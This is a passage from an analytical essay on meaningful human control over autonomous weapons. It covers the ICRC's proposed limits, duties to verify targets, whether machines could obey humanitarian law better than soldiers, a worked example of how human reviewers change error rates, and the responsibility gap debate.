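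For autonomous weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC would permit only targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. Unlike the bus, these are likely to have the same status when they are struck as when the weapon was activated. The ICRC also asks for limits on the area, duration and number of strikes, for use only where civilians are absent, and for human supervision as far as feasible. Neither the ban nor the "by nature" limit was in the draft text before the Geneva negotiators in August 2026, although earlier drafts had included the limit. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the November review conference then ended without launching treaty negotiations.

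The line between people and objects is less clear than the proposal suggests, because a tank usually has a crew. A study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted in ICRC (2021), acknowledges that the ethical concerns could extend to inhabited military aircraft, vehicles and buildings. A tank remains a military objective while its crew are trying to surrender, so the "by nature" limit protects bystanders much better than it protects the people inside. In a later article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini group occupied vehicles with human combatants when they classify targets. That seems the better place to draw the line if the concern is for everyone a weapon may kill.

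### What opponents of a ban can say

Opponents of a ban can argue that it would lead to more deaths. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, lawyers including Michael Schmitt, Kenneth Anderson, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli have argued, like Arkin, that autonomous weapons may eventually comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers. For example, when a car fails to stop at a checkpoint, a machine could wait until the driver's intentions are clear, while a frightened soldier might shoot. If such a machine killed fewer civilians, the duty to take precautions, which the ICRC invokes against autonomous weapons, might require a commander to use it.

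This argument depends on how well the machines perform, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that nobody can rule out autonomous weapons that comply with the law. They conclude that present failures justify a moratorium but not a permanent ban. The ICRC goes further and denies that anyone could reduce the necessary judgements to numbers in a target profile. A critic could reply that a modern system can learn to recognise surrender from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. But the ICRC also wants to prohibit weapons whose users cannot understand and predict their effects, and it names machine learning as a likely cause of this problem. Defenders of a learned system would have to show that it recognises surrender reliably and that its users can tell when it will fail, which is demanding but not obviously impossible.

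Schmitt also points out that "not every battlespace contains civilians", so a total ban would cover deserts and open sea, where the risk to civilians is slight. This is true, but soldiers in a desert can still be wounded or surrender, so it doesn't answer the ICRC's argument about fighters.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a philosophical paper, takes a more moderate position that answers that argument better. It holds that states should prohibit weapons that operate without a supervisor, but that some weapons with a person "on the loop" may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. A supervisor who sees a soldier raise both hands can stop the attack. The ICRC's ban would also prohibit these supervised weapons, but its argument about surrender is weaker against them because it depends on whether the supervisor would notice the gesture and react in time. The ICRC's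 case is persuasive against unsupervised weapons that target people. Against supervised ones, it relies more on the risks of police use and proliferation, which states might reduce by other means, such as export controls.

### Peace as a reason for control

Everyone has an interest in peace, but nobody can claim it from a particular operator as the family in the farmhouse can claim not to be bombed. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore distinguish two kinds of argument. Duty-based (deontological) arguments appeal to what commanders and operators owe to the people they may harm. Outcome-based (consequentialist) arguments compare the likely results of states permitting a weapon with those of banning it. The claim that robots would save lives is outcome-based, and Amoroso and Tamburrini object that people who make it usually count only what happens on the battlefield and assume that the rest of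 the world stays the same.

Heyns warned that autonomous weapons might make governments more willing to go to war. The prospect of dead soldiers makes voters and parliaments cautious. In 2013 the American and British governments gave up plans to attack the Assad regime in Syria, apparently because of opposition from the public and legislators. Autonomous weapons could weaken this restraint, but so could remotely piloted drones, even though a person controls every shot they fire. The worry is about replacing troops with machines, so closer human control over each attack would do little to relieve it.

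Human control is much more relevant to unplanned escalation. Suppose two states patrol a disputed strait with unmanned boats that return fire automatically. One boat mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and shoots, the other side's boats respond, and both fleets are fighting before either government knows. Nobody has died, but the two states may be heading for a war that neither chose. If a person had been required to approve the first shot, they would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

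Some machines can be destabilising without firing. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of autonomous underwater vehicles that trail submarines carrying nuclear missiles. States count on those submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate, so making them easy to find could weaken nuclear deterrence without directly hurting anyone.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose two rules for combining the two sorts of argument. When duties to individuals or their rights are at stake, no expected benefit can override duty-based conclusions against autonomous weapons. When none are at stake, as with the underwater vehicles, the decision depends on outcomes. Amoroso and Tamburrini base the first rule on international law, which treats certain norms as peremptory, meaning that states may not depart from them for any reason. They count the basic principles of humanitarian law among these norms.

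This is open to doubt as a general ranking. Lawyers commonly count the prohibition of aggression as a peremptory norm too, so the law does not plainly put protecting individuals above protecting peace. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that permitting a weapon is not itself an act of aggression, even if it makes aggression more likely. The ranking matters most for a weapon that would target people but save lives overall and destabilise nothing, because outcomes would then favour the weapon and only the duties would count against it. Anyone who thinks that saving enough lives can outweigh a duty will reject the ranking in that case.

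In the later article, Amoroso and Tamburrini claim more narrowly that concerns about peace are "comparatively less relevant" to deciding what human control must contain. This is easier to defend, because an operator has little say in whether a country goes to war. They add that control designed to protect individuals also slows fighting to a human pace, which reduces the risk of runaway exchanges between machines, except in some uses of defensive weapons.

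The boats in the strait are still a problem for the narrower claim. With nobody in range, there is no civilian to save, probably no war crime to answer for and no decision to kill, so none of the three roles clearly needs a person. The best reason to require one is the danger of escalation, which suggests that preventing escalation should be a separate task of the person in control.

### When waiting for approval costs lives

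Israel's Iron Dome tracks incoming rockets and launches interceptors only at those heading for areas its operators have chosen to protect. Suppose a rocket will reach a town in twenty seconds, the interceptor must launch within six, and an operator needs ten to study the rocket's path and approve the launch. Requiring a person to approve every launch would then leave the town undefended. If thirty rockets came at once, one operator would need five minutes to approve all the launches.

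The rule would protect very few people in return. Nobody is inside the rocket, and the interceptor is not aimed at the crew who fired the rocket. The system mainly endangers passengers in an aircraft it might mistake for a rocket and anyone underneath the falling debris. Officers can do most of what is needed to protect these people before the attack. They can choose the protected area, test whether the radar distinguishes aircraft from rockets, close the airspace and switch the system off when a plane has to pass. A supervisor can also shut the system down if it malfunctions, though probably not in time to stop the first mistaken shot.

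Amoroso and Tamburrini reach a similar result. They regard full human control over every shot as a serious security risk here, on both humanitarian and military grounds, and they accept less control than they would for most weapons. The ICRC's proposal would probably also allow the system, since a rocket is military by nature. The proposal's condition that civilians be absent would have to refer to where the interceptor takes effect, because the town is full of civilians.

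Speed alone does not justify the exception. Some armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, which shoot down anti-tank rockets moments before they hit. The crew have no more time to deliberate than the operators of Iron Dome, but in a crowded street bystanders may be only a few metres away. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require approval before these systems fire where many civilians are present. This would put the crew in greater danger, but they are soldiers, and a commander who finds the danger too great can keep the vehicle out of the street.

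## Human control as a safeguard against unlawful attacks

A person who approves or supervises an attack protects bystanders only by recognising when it would be unlawful and stopping it. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign people this role because weapons make errors and circumstances change. To fulfil it, a person must know enough to judge the attack, actually check it, and be able to stop the weapon. Someone can sit at the controls and still fail to meet any of these conditions.

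Suppose a drone's software reports a rocket launcher under trees beside a farm track, and an officer thirty kilometres away must decide whether to approve a strike. The officer needs to know what the software based its match on, how old the picture is and who lives on the farm. The ICRC says users must also understand how a weapon's sensors perform at night, in bad weather and against decoys or jamming.

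The officer then compares the report with other information. The "launcher" might be a lorry carrying pipes, or its crew might have raised their hands. This check helps most when the officer has a source that the software lacked, such as a second camera or a call from troops nearby. An officer who sees only the image that the software classified may well mistake the pipes for a launcher too.

A supervisor can stop the attack by refusing approval, sending the drone round again or diverting the missile in flight. But if the missile takes forty seconds to arrive and accepts no further commands, the supervisor can't stop it after approving the attack, even if a school bus turns onto the track ten seconds later. The ICRC wants users to be able to watch autonomous weapons, intervene and switch them off in time. Weapons that don't allow this should destroy or disable themselves, with a backup in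 case that fails. A self-destruct timer is still a poor substitute for a supervisor, because it limits how long a weapon can make mistakes but can't detect them.

### The duty to verify a target

The law already requires much of this work, because the precautions in Additional Protocol I include a duty to verify targets. Sari divides this duty into four elements, which for the launcher would look like this:

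- Gathering information: someone finds out what the object is and what is happening around it, from drone video, radar or soldiers' reports.
- Assessing reliability: someone works out how far to trust that information, given that the video may be blurred or the object may be a decoy.
- Legal characterisation: someone applies the law to the facts and concludes that the object is a military objective.
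- Individuation: someone confirms that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one that the other three steps were about.

Individuation is the element that autonomous weapons make difficult. Everyone agrees that rocket launchers are military objectives, but the vehicle on the screen could be an ice-cream van. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) uses this example in a shorter version of Sari's argument. Courts have also looked at particular targets. In 2005, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none, and they did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

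In NATO's targeting cycle, different people supply these elements, from the analysts who gather the information to the crew whose positive identification completes individuation. No single stage fulfils the whole duty, which continues until the strike. The British manual on the law of war gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. A commander who bombs the empty building based on last week's target list has not verified the target.

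The duty requires effort, not success. The states that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly. Commanders may take into account the danger to scouts and other demands on their drones. States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that attackers should get more information if they have even slight doubt, which many lawyers consider unrealistic. Sari thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do, so it is wrong to look for one fixed threshold. On that view, an officer could act on weaker evidence against a launcher that seems about to fire on a town than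 against one that has been parked for a week.

### Which checks move to the machine

To show how people and machines can share these four elements, Sari compares two configurations modelled on real Israeli weapons.

In the configuration based on the Harpy, people complete the legal characterisation before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, load a library of those radars' signals and set how close a match has to be. The weapon then searches its area for signals, compares each one with the library and picks out the radar it will attack. It therefore performs individuation and part of the information gathering and reliability assessment. But its share of the work is modest, because the signal it detects is the same feature people used to define the target. It also dives as soon as it has a match, so it does not need to track a target over time, and it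 breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objected that a Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. This is a serious problem, but mainly one of proportionality and precautions, because an enemy air-defence radar is a lawful target even on a school roof. The Harpy may have identified the radar correctly, but it cannot detect the children underneath. Someone has to rule out that danger by choosing the area and time of the attack, or by watching and calling it off.

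The other configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. In normal use, the operator chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari imagines a wider use, in which people send the weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. People would still define the target categories and set the confidence level. The weapon would find possible targets, classify and rank them, divide its attacks among them and track each target until impact.

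This gives the machine a larger share of verification, for two reasons. First, the SPICE-250 relies on visual features that it has learned to associate with a type of target, and these are only a proxy for what matters legally. An old self-propelled gun displayed as a monument looks much like one in service. Second, there is a delay between detecting an object and hitting it. If a self-propelled gun drives under a bridge and a combine harvester comes out the other side, the weapon has to recognise that it has lost its target. Sari also worries about systems that keep learning in use. If such a system adjusted its own target profile, it would partly redraw the legal category that people had approved.

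### Can a commander finish the checks before launch?

The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Because an autonomous weapon acts alone after activation, the ICRC concludes that users must make this determination by the time they activate it. It treats each attack as beginning at activation, much as some treaty rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays them. Before activation, users must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active. They must also allow for foreseeable changes. Using a weapon against a certain type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if similar civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it.

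Sari replies that users cannot finish verifying a target when they activate the weapon, because there is not yet a particular object to verify. They can establish that hostile radars are lawful targets, but only the weapon will establish that a given signal comes from one. He also doubts that anyone can separate the technical tasks the ICRC allows machines to do from the legal judgements it reserves for people. When a Harpy matches a signal to its library, it is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and both are parts of the legal duty.

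Sari's third objection, in the Lieber Institute article, is that the ICRC's own statements conflict. The ICRC says that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information during an attack as far as feasible, and that instructions given in advance are not enough. If the attack begins when the weapon is activated, a weapon that selects its own targets will have to do this work itself. Sari concludes that the ICRC's principle, applied consistently, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. A few lawyers accept that result, but the ICRC would permit some autonomous weapons under restrictions.

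The ICRC has a better answer to the point about individuation than Sari allows. Suppose a commander has verified that every radar transmitting in a stretch of desert belongs to the enemy's air defences. Whichever one the Harpy hits will then be a lawful target, so the commander doesn't need to know in advance which it will be. This works only while no new radar appears in the area, which is why the ICRC asks for small areas and short running times. The ICRC can also answer the point about later information by having a human supervisor collect that information.

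But the commander is still predicting what will be in the desert, and a relief agency could set up a radar at an airstrip an hour after launch. In a town, where vehicles and people come and go constantly, hardly any commander could verify the whole set. The ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from such places. Sari would allow them if they could verify targets well enough, so the disagreement is practical.

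The same timing problem affects proportionality, since nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders before knowing which object the weapon will strike and where. Sari sees three ways to handle checks that remain after launch. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, who would make the assessment before it fires, though this slows the attack. The weapon could make the assessment itself, but nearly everyone agrees that current systems lack the judgement proportionality requires. Or the weapon could break off whenever an attack might harm civilians or their property. This option is the easiest to build and probably the safest for civilians, but it would make the weapon much less useful, because a barn or a parked car beside the rocket launcher would be enough to call off the strike.

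Sari finds nothing in the verification rule that requires a person to carry out any part of it. He thinks a machine could even apply the presumption that a person or object is civilian in cases of doubt, by not firing when its confidence is below a set level. The rule is addressed to people, but they may use machines to comply with it if the machines meet the legal standard for people. If he is right, the case for human control as a safeguard depends heavily on whether people catch unlawful attacks that machines would carry out.

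### Would machines obey the law better?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written around 2010, Arkin expected machines to obey the law better than soldiers, partly because they feel no fear or anger. A robot also does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It can carry sensors that are better than human eyes and quickly combine information from many sources. It might also record crimes by the soldiers around it and so discourage such crimes.

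Another of Arkin's reasons is that people under stress ignore evidence that contradicts what they already expect, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment. He suggests that this contributed to the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The case is difficult for those who defend human control as a safeguard, because the crew made the kind of mistake that human control is supposed to prevent.

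Arkin also cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Some 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

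These figures are good evidence that human control does not guarantee lawful conduct, but weaker evidence in favor of autonomous weapons, because they concern abuse and attitudes, not how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter. Removing anger from the decision to attack does not prevent a machine from misclassifying an image. Arkin acknowledged that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed, and his list of unsolved problems included software that could tell combatants from non-combatants.

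Arkin had designed software to check a robot's proposed actions against ethical rules, but it depended entirely on information from perception systems that nobody had yet built, a gap Sharkey thought was fatal. Calling the software "ethical" described what its designer hoped for more than what it did. Sharkey argued that robots lacked three things needed to comply with the principle of distinction: sensors that could separate fighters from civilians, a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program, and the common sense to understand a battlefield. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond computers, and thought that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years.

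Much of this is now out of date. In 2019, seven years after Sharkey wrote, the Israeli company Rafael announced target recognition based on deep learning for the SPICE-250. Systems that learn from examples also weaken the objection about definitions. The case for human control should not depend on the limits of computers in 2012.

Part of Sharkey's objection still holds, because some legally important facts do not show up in an image. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon built to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. If the two look identical, more training on pictures of trucks will not help tell them apart, but knowing where the truck came from or who got into it would. A human reviewer who has only the picture is no better off than the machine, so the advantage depends on which of them has that extra information.

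Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is clearer about where armed forces use autonomous weapons than about how often the weapons are wrong. According to the ICRC, these weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a person supervising. Success in those conditions is weak evidence of how they would perform in a crowded street. Conditions have been harder in the war in Ukraine, where Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, reports that increasingly autonomous systems are in broad use. Both armies have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults, which makes targets harder for both people and machines to identify. Armed forces rarely publish their weapons' error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether Arkin's prediction has come true for target recognition in combat.

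Wood argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, so critics are asking the wrong question. A system that cannot recognise surrender may be lawful for shooting down missiles at sea. Where people might be hit, the law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so the weapon's failure to recognise them is no excuse. Its users must either give it the ability to recognise such people or restrict it to situations where the enemy is clearly still able to fight. Wood concludes that distinction cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons.

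This is a good reply to the claim that such weapons are unlawful in themselves. But it makes human control more important as a safeguard, because somebody has to know the weapon's limits and keep it within them. Sparrow (2016), a critic of these weapons, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He also objects on grounds of respect for the enemy, and that objection would apply however well the machines performed.

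### Why a better machine may still need a check

Amoroso and Tamburrini answer Arkin that people and machines make different mistakes, so a person may catch some of a machine's errors even if the machine makes fewer errors overall than a soldier. In the 2010s, researchers made small changes to images and objects that led recognition software to mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. Hardly anyone would make those mistakes, but people get tired and overlook things that software finds easily.

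In an invented example, an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 200 are military. A recognition system correctly flags 95% of the military objects, or 190, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800, or 196. Just over half of its flags are wrong, despite its low error rate on each kind of object, because non-military objects far outnumber military ones.

Now suppose a person reviews every flag before an attack. A careful reviewer rejects 80% of the false flags, while a weak reviewer rejects only 10% of them, perhaps from trusting the machine too much. Both reject 5% of the correct flags.

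| Arrangement | Military objects attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 190 | 196 | 51% |
| Careful reviewer | about 181 | about 39 | 18% |
| Weak reviewer | about 181 | about 176 | 49% |

Both reviewers lose about ten lawful attacks, but the careful one prevents about 157 wrongful attacks and the weak one only twenty.

Even if Arkin is right that machines can perform better than soldiers on average, it would be a mistake to remove a careful reviewer. If soldiers searching the same area without the system found 90% of the military objects and wrongly picked out 3% of the others, they would attack 180 military objects and 294 others. The machine alone does better on both counts, but the machine with a careful reviewer attacks about as many military objects as the soldiers would and far fewer of the others.

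The arithmetic assumes that every object is either military or not and stays that way, that the weapon attacks everything that passes review, and that all wrongful attacks count equally, whether they hit an empty shed or a full bus. The result also depends heavily on the share of objects that are military. If 5,000 of the 10,000 objects were military, the same system would produce 4,750 correct flags and only 100 false ones, so about 2% of its flags would be wrong. A weapon that performs well against a tank division could therefore perform terribly in a town with the same software.

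The most doubtful assumption is that a reviewer can reject 80% of the false flags. Those 196 objects are the ones that looked most like military targets to the system. If they also look military to a reviewer who has only the same images, the true figure could be much lower. The 80% figure is more plausible if the reviewer has other information or if the system makes mistakes that a person would find obvious.

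A human check can also make matters worse if the reviewer rejects a larger share of correct flags than of false ones, because the remaining attacks are then more likely to be wrongful. A reviewer who rejects 10% of the false flags and 20% of the correct ones would raise the share of wrongful attacks from 51% to 54%. The number of wrongful attacks would still fall, but with a defensive weapon, each rejection of a correct flag could let a rocket hit a town.

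The delay caused by a review can also lead to wrongful attacks. The weak reviewer removes only twenty false flags. Suppose the review takes ten minutes, and in that time more than twenty of the remaining military targets stop being military targets, for example because troops get off the buses they had taken over. If nobody checks again, the review will have led to more wrongful attacks than it prevented.

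The worst case may be a commander who relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes and so makes the system less strict. If it now flags 5% of the ordinary objects, it produces 490 false flags. A careful reviewer would miss 98 of them, still fewer than the 196 that the stricter system produced without a reviewer. A weak reviewer would miss 441, more than twice as many as the stricter system produced.

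Whether the law requires a human check depends on the check's effects. On Sari's reading, people must take part in verification when this is feasible and they can verify targets with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. An attacker with time to spare could hardly justify leaving out a careful human reviewer. Sari would permit a machine to do all the verification only if it can verify targets above the required threshold of doubt and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

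The system in the example would fail that test even under Norway's fairly lenient standard, which requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful. Only 49% of the system's flags are correct, so a typical flag does not meet the standard without other evidence. After the weak review, 51% of the remaining flags are correct, so a typical flag just meets it, although 176 of the original 196 mistakes are still on the list.

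## Human control as the basis of responsibility

Even a careful reviewer will let some wrongful attacks through. When one kills a family, the survivors will want to know who is responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini's responsibility role requires a person in control of the attack whom others can rightly hold to account. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that there will be no such person once a machine picks the target, a problem they call an accountability gap or responsibility gap.

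People can be responsible for a death in several senses, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. People are answerable if others can fairly demand an explanation from them, and perhaps an apology. They are blameworthy if they acted badly. They are guilty of a crime only if a prosecutor can prove that they did what the law forbids with the required state of mind, which for war crimes is normally intent or knowledge.

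In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow treats the responsibility gap as a reason not to use such weapons at all. He holds that a war can be just only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, an army that kills enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Identifying the people responsible for war crimes is also a practical requirement for prosecuting them. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

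### A radar beside a school

Suppose a brigade launches a weapon like the Harpy at nine in the morning to search a valley for air-defence radars. At noon the enemy drives a mobile radar into the yard of a village school and switches it on. The weapon detects the signal, dives and destroys the radar, killing its three crew members and twenty children in the classroom behind it. The radar is a lawful target, but destroying it is not worth the lives of twenty children. A pilot who saw the classroom and fired anyway could stand trial for a war crime.

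The commander chose the valley and the hours, and knew that some of the enemy's radars could move. But that morning's intelligence placed every known radar on a ridge far from the nearest house. Launching a disproportionate attack is a crime if the attacker knows the civilian harm will be excessive, and this commander did not know this. If recklessness is enough for a conviction, as international judges have sometimes held, a prosecutor could argue that the commander consciously ignored the chance that a radar would move. If the court requires knowledge, the most serious charge left may be carelessness.

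The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't help much. It holds superiors responsible for crimes committed by people under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Here no subordinate has committed a crime, and the weapon can't commit one. As Miller (2025) explains in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, a machine has functional states but no intentions, so it lacks the guilty mind that criminal law requires.

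The operator loaded the library of radar signals and launched the weapon on the commander's order. After launch, the operator had no picture of the target and could not call the weapon back.

The programmer wrote the signal-matching software years earlier, and it worked, since it found a hostile radar. The programmer knew that the weapon could not detect what stood next to a radar, but did not know who would use it or where. The manufacturer had warned of this limitation in the manual. Sparrow thinks that a clear warning passes responsibility to whoever sends the weapon into battle despite it. It would be different if the company had hidden the limitation or if a negligent error in the code had caused the strike.

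The state officials who tested the weapon and reviewed its legality can argue that no test covers every battlefield. The state may have broken international law and may owe reparations, but no court can imprison it. The enemy officer who placed a radar beside a school probably broke the law too, but the attacker still has its own duties to the children.

All of these people contributed to the deaths, and each has a defence that might be honest. But this may not be the gap Sparrow had in mind. In his example, a far more sophisticated machine knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. Blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because the commander's orders did not determine the machine's choice. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because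 it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions that adults do not fully control but cannot bear the blame for them.

A Harpy makes no choices of that kind. Sparrow likens the autonomous weapons that existed when he was writing to long-range artillery. The officer who gives the order accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and remains responsible if they do. By that reasoning, the commander is morally responsible for the deaths at the school. However, the commander may not have committed a crime.

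### What the commander controls

People who say the commander is not responsible usually mean that the commander had no control over what the weapon did. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich examined this claim with a definition he calls robust tracking control. A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order the person can give;
2. if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
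3. if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of those situations.

The second condition excludes lucky hits, and the third excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time meets all three, provided nobody else was about to bomb it.

In the valley, the commander ordered the launch. The third condition holds because the weapon would not have hit the radar in the schoolyard without that order. The second condition fails because on many similar mornings the radar would have stayed on the ridge or not been transmitting, or the weapon would have found another radar first. The commander therefore did not control whether this radar was struck.

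Himmelreich still thinks the commander is responsible, because the commander did control something broader, which was whether a weapon that might strike some radar was in the air at all. The commander must answer for the risk imposed by launching it. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. A commander with good intentions may be answerable without being blameworthy, like the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber and loses one of the rangers.

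This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is morally responsible. But control over whether a weapon hits "some radar or none" is very little control, since anyone who launches a weapon has it. The villagers need someone to control whether the weapon strikes only where it will not kill large numbers of civilians.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use Himmelreich's definition to show how easily a commander can lose that sort of control. To claim it, the commander must be confident that their picture of the battlefield is accurate in every relevant respect. This may be reasonable over an empty desert, because a strike harms no bystanders in any similar situation. In the valley, the similar situations include some in which a radar moves into the village and the same order kills children, so the second condition fails for the outcome that matters most. The commander's picture becomes even less reliable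 if the enemy has autonomous weapons that react to the first one. After a disaster, the commander can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody could have predicted it.

Himmelreich answers that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and that commanders will know roughly how often from tests before deployment. He adds that people who make such high-stakes decisions have a greater duty to find out. This is enough to make the commander answerable for the launch, which closes most of the gap in moral responsibility. But a criminal court might need proof that the commander knew this attack would kill twenty children, and Himmelreich's argument does not provide it, so the gap in criminal responsibility remains.

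### The careful commander

Susanne Burri, another philosopher, thinks care before launch can deal with the problem. In her view, a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where they can identify conditions that make its use of lethal force morally permissible, and a commander who uses it in other conditions is responsible for the harm. Olsthoorn, in *Lethal Military Robots*, also concludes that responsibility typically stays with commanders, even when the robots act autonomously.

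Burri's rule makes the gap much smaller. If the commander had no good reason to expect the radars to stay on the ridge, launching a weapon that would circle over an inhabited valley for hours was wrong. If the commander had excellent reasons and the enemy did something extraordinary, the deaths may be the kind of tragic accident that any weapon can cause.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object that commanders will often be unable to make the assessment Burri asks for. She could reply that commanders who can't make it must not launch. But she would then be conceding a good deal to the supporters of human control, because responsibility would depend on the commander knowing enough about the weapon and the area before using it. The two sides would still disagree about whether anyone has to do anything after the launch. Burri's rule also needs enforcing, and a court that can punish only intentional or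 knowing violations will have trouble enforcing a duty of care.

Miller thinks there is no moral gap, because everyone who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable shares responsibility for using it. There can still be gaps in law, but he suggests that armed forces can close them by redesigning people's jobs. The brigade could have required a named officer to confirm every half-hour that no radar had left the ridge, and given that officer the means to end the mission. An officer who skipped the noon check would then have failed in a specific duty. That might not be a war crime, but it could lead to disciplinary action, or to prosecution if national law made such failures an offence.

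### Tracking and tracing

Himmelreich's definition covers whether outcomes follow orders, but not whether the person giving the orders understands the weapon. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) requires more. It starts from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this theory to processes that include machines, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

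The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children are at the target, the system should detect them, and if there are none, it should not report any. The presence or absence of children must also be what causes its response. Researchers once found that software trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It gave the right answers for other pictures but failed when shown a husky in the snow. The weapon over the valley responds very well to radar signals. But the commander also had reason to spare children, and after launch nothing in the system responded to that reason.

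The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to steer, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

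Tracking adds a test of the system's behaviour, and tracing adds a requirement that the same person understands that behaviour and accepts responsibility for it. Suppose the programmers know that the weapon can't detect a school, but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for every strike, but believes after a short training course that the weapon avoids buildings. Everyone has acted in good faith, yet nobody meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though the weapon's makers knew its limits well.

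Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give this answer to the lawyer Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. A general can follow a procedure that requires considering the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in a particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff can switch it off and whether the enemy could hack it, yet still not understand the answers. They therefore want better training for commanders, and they think designers have a duty to build systems that users can check. On their view, tracing helps prevent harm as well as identify who is to blame afterwards, because a person who understands the weapon and expects to answer for it has both the ability and the motive to prevent the harm.

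Neither condition guarantees that an attack is lawful. A commander who chooses a weapon for an unlawful attack because they know it cannot comply with the law meets both conditions and is plainly guilty. An account of responsibility should give that result, but it means that control in this sense doesn't fill the safeguard role.

### Limits in place of a supervisor

Wood (2026) criticizes the tracking condition in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing that people control many things that do not respond to moral reasons. An office thermostat, for example, does not adjust for a visitor whose medical condition requires a warm room. If the visitor falls ill, the owner of the office has been thoughtless but has not lost control of the thermostat. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons.

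Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the "system" includes the operators as well as the hardware, so the weapon need not understand anything as long as somebody can react on its behalf. This reply doesn't cover a weapon that flies alone for hours. For such weapons, Wood argues instead that people stay responsible through the limits they set before launch, such as the area, hours, warhead size and target profile.

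The users of an anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer can keep it away from building sites and send it out only at night. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, they took a known risk, like a soldier who isn't certain that a building is free of civilians but throws a grenade into it when the enemy is firing from inside. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what its users decided. He requires the users to be competent and rules out weapons that keep learning in the field.

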